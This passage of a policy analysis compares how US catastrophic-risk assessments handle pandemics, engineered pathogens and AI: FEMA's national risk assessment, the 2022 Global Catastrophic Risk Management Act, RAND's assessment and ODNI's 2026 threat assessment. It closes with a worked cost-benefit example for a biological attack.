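In the introduction to the 2011 documentation, officials describe all the findings as provisional because the method, data and assumptions had not yet been formally reviewed. In 2015, contributors checked the unclassified text for factual errors and found some large ones. The text had given the fatality rate of the 1968 Hong Kong influenza pandemic as 0.5%, when the correct figure was 0.05%. Its best estimate of economic loss from floods was a tenth of the correct figure. On the UK's scales, a tenfold error in deaths or economic loss would usually move a score by at least one band. Far fewer people can catch such an error in the classified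 figures.

The unclassified documents are on an archive site run by a critic of how the government has handled them, so the collection may reflect the critic's choices. The critic admires the method but objects that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of DHS that took over the assessment, presented it to the public as objective evidence without outside review. By the critic's account, FEMA withheld four records as internal deliberations even though it had found no security reason to withhold them. State and local planners, who were supposed to use the assessment, had not received it.

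Governments have a fair reason to protect internal discussion, since officials may be less frank if every draft becomes public. That reason is much weaker once an agency has cited the finished analysis to support its policies. FEMA could have released the unclassified estimates for pandemics and floods, with their sources, without helping an attacker.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

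In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress asked for a different kind of assessment, limited to the largest dangers but covering a much longer period. The act became law that December as part of the annual defence bill, with support from both parties, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*.

The Act, now in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US federal code, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Neither definition sets a number of deaths or a cost, so analysts could disagree about whether COVID-19 qualified. The threshold is still clearly far above 1,000 deaths, where the UK's scale for deaths stops.

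A third, broader definition describes "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could cause the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation. A cyber attack that shut down the American power grid for months could therefore count, even if it did not set back civilisation worldwide.

Congress gave six examples of threats: severe global pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. It did not name AI, engineered pathogens or laboratories. AI misuse and engineered pathogens fit the last example, and a severe pandemic fits the first, whatever its cause. An engineered pandemic fits both, so assessors have to avoid counting it twice.

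The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment with officials from across the government, including health, defence, energy and justice. Their report to Congress must include:

- experts' estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- estimates for the most worrying individual threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible"
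- a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- an account of what limits the assessment and how further research could help.

Congress made an exception for individual threats that nobody can credibly estimate, but it still required an estimate of the total risk. That estimate is difficult to make, because if nobody can estimate the risk from engineered pathogens or AI, nobody can say much about a total that includes them.

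The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. That interval is reasonable for volcanoes but far too long for AI. An assessment written in late 2023 would have come before almost all the experiments on how much AI helps people with biology, and the next is not due until 2033.

The Act also requires the federal government's operational plans to include a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, such as food, water and shelter, in a very severe disaster. Under *Title 6—Domestic Security*, officials must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, state and local governments can barely function, and the armed forces cannot give much help. These assumptions suit a nuclear war better than most pandemics, which leave power stations intact but keep their staff at home. They are still a useful correction to scenarios in which the response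 always works, such as the UK's laboratory scenario.

FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year after it is added to the plans, and DHS must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the Act sets no deadline for adding the strategy, so a delay there would postpone both the exercise and the report. It also gives DHS no new powers beyond coordinating the work, so officials who concluded that unsafe laboratories or AI models were a major danger would have no authority under the Act to regulate them.

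### What RAND quantified

DHS and FEMA asked a federally funded research centre run by RAND to carry out the assessment, which remains the clearest public result of the Act. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers the five dangers named in the Act's list and uses AI as the sixth. It covers engineered pathogens together with natural pandemics. Its findings were meant to inform FEMA's response to the Act and do not necessarily represent DHS policy.

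The table shows the likelihoods in their summary. The last column converts the average frequencies to the Act's 30-year period, assuming a constant rate.

| Hazard | Likelihood in RAND's summary | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that could devastate a city | About once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid that could devastate a country | About once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
| Asteroid that could devastate the world | About once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
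| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | – |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | – |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | – |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | – |

The most exact figures are for natural hazards, because geologists can date old eruptions and astronomers can count asteroids. Nobody has a comparable record of engineered pandemics. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a pandemic caused by a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen. They also found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of the risks from AI.

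RAND treats AI as both a separate danger and one that makes others worse. AI could add to the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, or destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure. The UK likewise treats AI as worsening other risks, but RAND also lists it as a main hazard alongside pandemics.

Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities. Their caution is reasonable, because a guess about engineered pathogens printed beside a measured eruption rate would look equally reliable. But they could have reported a range of guesses, as they did for nuclear war. For example, estimates for a large human-caused outbreak in the later survey by Parry and colleagues ranged from 0.005% to 1% a year, or roughly 0.15–26% over 30 years at a constant rate. That range is enormous, and such an outbreak could be much smaller than the Act's idea of a catastrophe, but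 officials would still learn that the risk could be negligible or among the largest on the list.

RAND's chart plots how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global, against the quality of the evidence, so it also differs from a risk matrix. It lists natural and intentional pandemics separately, along with unaligned artificial general intelligence (highly capable AI whose goals conflict with people's) and AI's effects on existing risks. The summary discusses laboratory accidents, but the chart does not list them separately. The chart helps a government decide where to fund research, but it cannot show which danger to prevent first because neither axis measures likelihood or the number of deaths.

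Willis and colleagues at RAND advise governments to develop plans and strategies when adequate evidence supports the assessment, which could make that problem worse. By their own account, this condition favours planning for natural pandemics over engineered ones, and for volcanoes over AI. They also recommend more research and planning methods that can cope with irreducible uncertainty, which is better advice for a threat that could change faster than the evidence about it.

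RAND's suggestions for pandemics include making laboratory experiments safer, preventing misuse of technology and developing medical countermeasures faster. For AI, RAND judged response and recovery "not applicable" because how a catastrophe might develop was too uncertain. This is too pessimistic about AI misuse, because RAND's advice on pandemics would also apply to an epidemic that someone started with AI's help.

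### The Annual Threat Assessment

American intelligence agencies publish a different kind of assessment each year, without scores or a matrix. The latest is the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. It covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States, mainly over the following year, and uses information available by 14 March 2026.

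The headings began with threats to the American homeland, including drug trafficking, migration and terrorism. Technology came next, divided into AI and quantum computing, followed by military forces, space, cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and finally the regions of the world. Biological weapons, a kind of WMD, had no separate heading, and neither did pandemics or laboratory research.

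Except for placing the homeland first, ODNI arranged the material by type of threat and by region, so AI coming before WMD does not mean that analysts consider it more dangerous. ODNI also names WMD among its top concerns for the homeland in the coming year, along with organised crime, drugs, migration, Islamist terrorism and competition between major powers. But it does not give a probability that anyone will use a biological weapon.

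The assessment gives numbers for things analysts can count or project. ODNI reports more than 38,000 American deaths from synthetic opioids in a year. *ODNI Flags Expanding Missile, Cyber Threats to US* (Collins, 2026) reports that the agencies expect the number of missiles that could threaten the country to grow from over 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The number of missiles an enemy has is a measure of its capability, but it is little help in predicting whether the enemy will launch them.

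The United States assesses AI largely as a source of national power. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, describes a shift towards treating technology as a contest between countries, with China as the main competitor. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, also told senators that attackers had used AI in 2025 to steal data and extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. No assessor yet has a comparable record of actual biological attacks using AI.

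Infostart's *Kiderült, nem orosz ármány volt az amerikai külföldi biolaborok ügye* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a separate review three months later, in which the intelligence agencies examined foreign laboratories that had received American public money. The agencies found that several had done research with heightened biological risks, some of it under minimal supervision. They also found that some laboratories in Ukraine held dangerous pathogens and were exposed to attack or seizure because of the war.

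The findings need careful reading because Gabbard used them to criticise earlier administrations. A public health laboratory may store a dangerous pathogen for use in diagnosis, so the pathogen's presence is not evidence of a weapons programme. The war is still a concern for risk assessment, because a missile that hits a laboratory could accidentally release a pathogen even if the staff make no mistakes and the laboratory has a good safety record. The UK and Swiss scenarios do not include a release of this kind.

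ODNI also told the agencies to collect more information on foreign laboratories' security procedures and the pathogens they hold. The information could improve estimates of how many laboratories might have a serious leak.

### A biological attack in each format

The three formats give a reader different information about the same attack.

| | UK register | Strategic National Risk Assessment | Annual Threat Assessment |
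|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | One score for a two-year period | Low, best and high frequency | Description in words |
| Harm | One overall score | Low, best and high figures for most kinds of harm | Description in words |
| Public information on biological attack | Average scores for groups of CBRN attacks | Definition, and estimates of displacement and environmental damage | The unclassified text |
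| Latest edition | July 2026 | 2015, with attack figures from 2011 | March 2026 |

Suppose the best estimate of an attack's yearly chance is 0.2%, with a low estimate of 0.01% and a high estimate of 2%. Over two years the best estimate is about 0.4%, which gets a likelihood score of 2 in the UK. Suppose also that the attack would cost $50 billion, and that a safeguard costing $20 million a year would halve its likelihood.

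Across the full range of estimates for the yearly chance, the safeguard would save an average of $2.5 million a year at the low estimate, $50 million at the best estimate and $500 million at the high one. It is probably worth buying, but it might not pay for itself. A minister who knew only the score would miss this, because the score implies a yearly chance between about 0.1% and 0.5%. The average saving would then be $25–125 million a year, and buying the safeguard would look like an easy decision.

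A narrative cannot support that calculation, but it can help the minister choose the right safeguard. Unlike a score or a range, it lets analysts explain whether the main danger comes from a state or a small group.

A narrative is also easier to update. Analysts can report within weeks that a state has restarted a weapons programme, without first agreeing how much this changes a probability. But narratives are hard to check afterwards. If ODNI describes a threat as serious for ten years and no attack happens, that doesn't show whether the description was right.

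Estimated ranges would best show the effect of AI, if officials updated them. In the earlier calculation with two agents, the yearly chance of a successful attack was 0.22%. It would rise to 0.37% if AI doubled the success rate for agent A alone, and to 0.44% if AI doubled both rates. Analysts could repeat the calculation whenever a new laboratory trial changed their estimates of these success rates. They could also add separate paths for attacks by states, which the 2011 definition left out.
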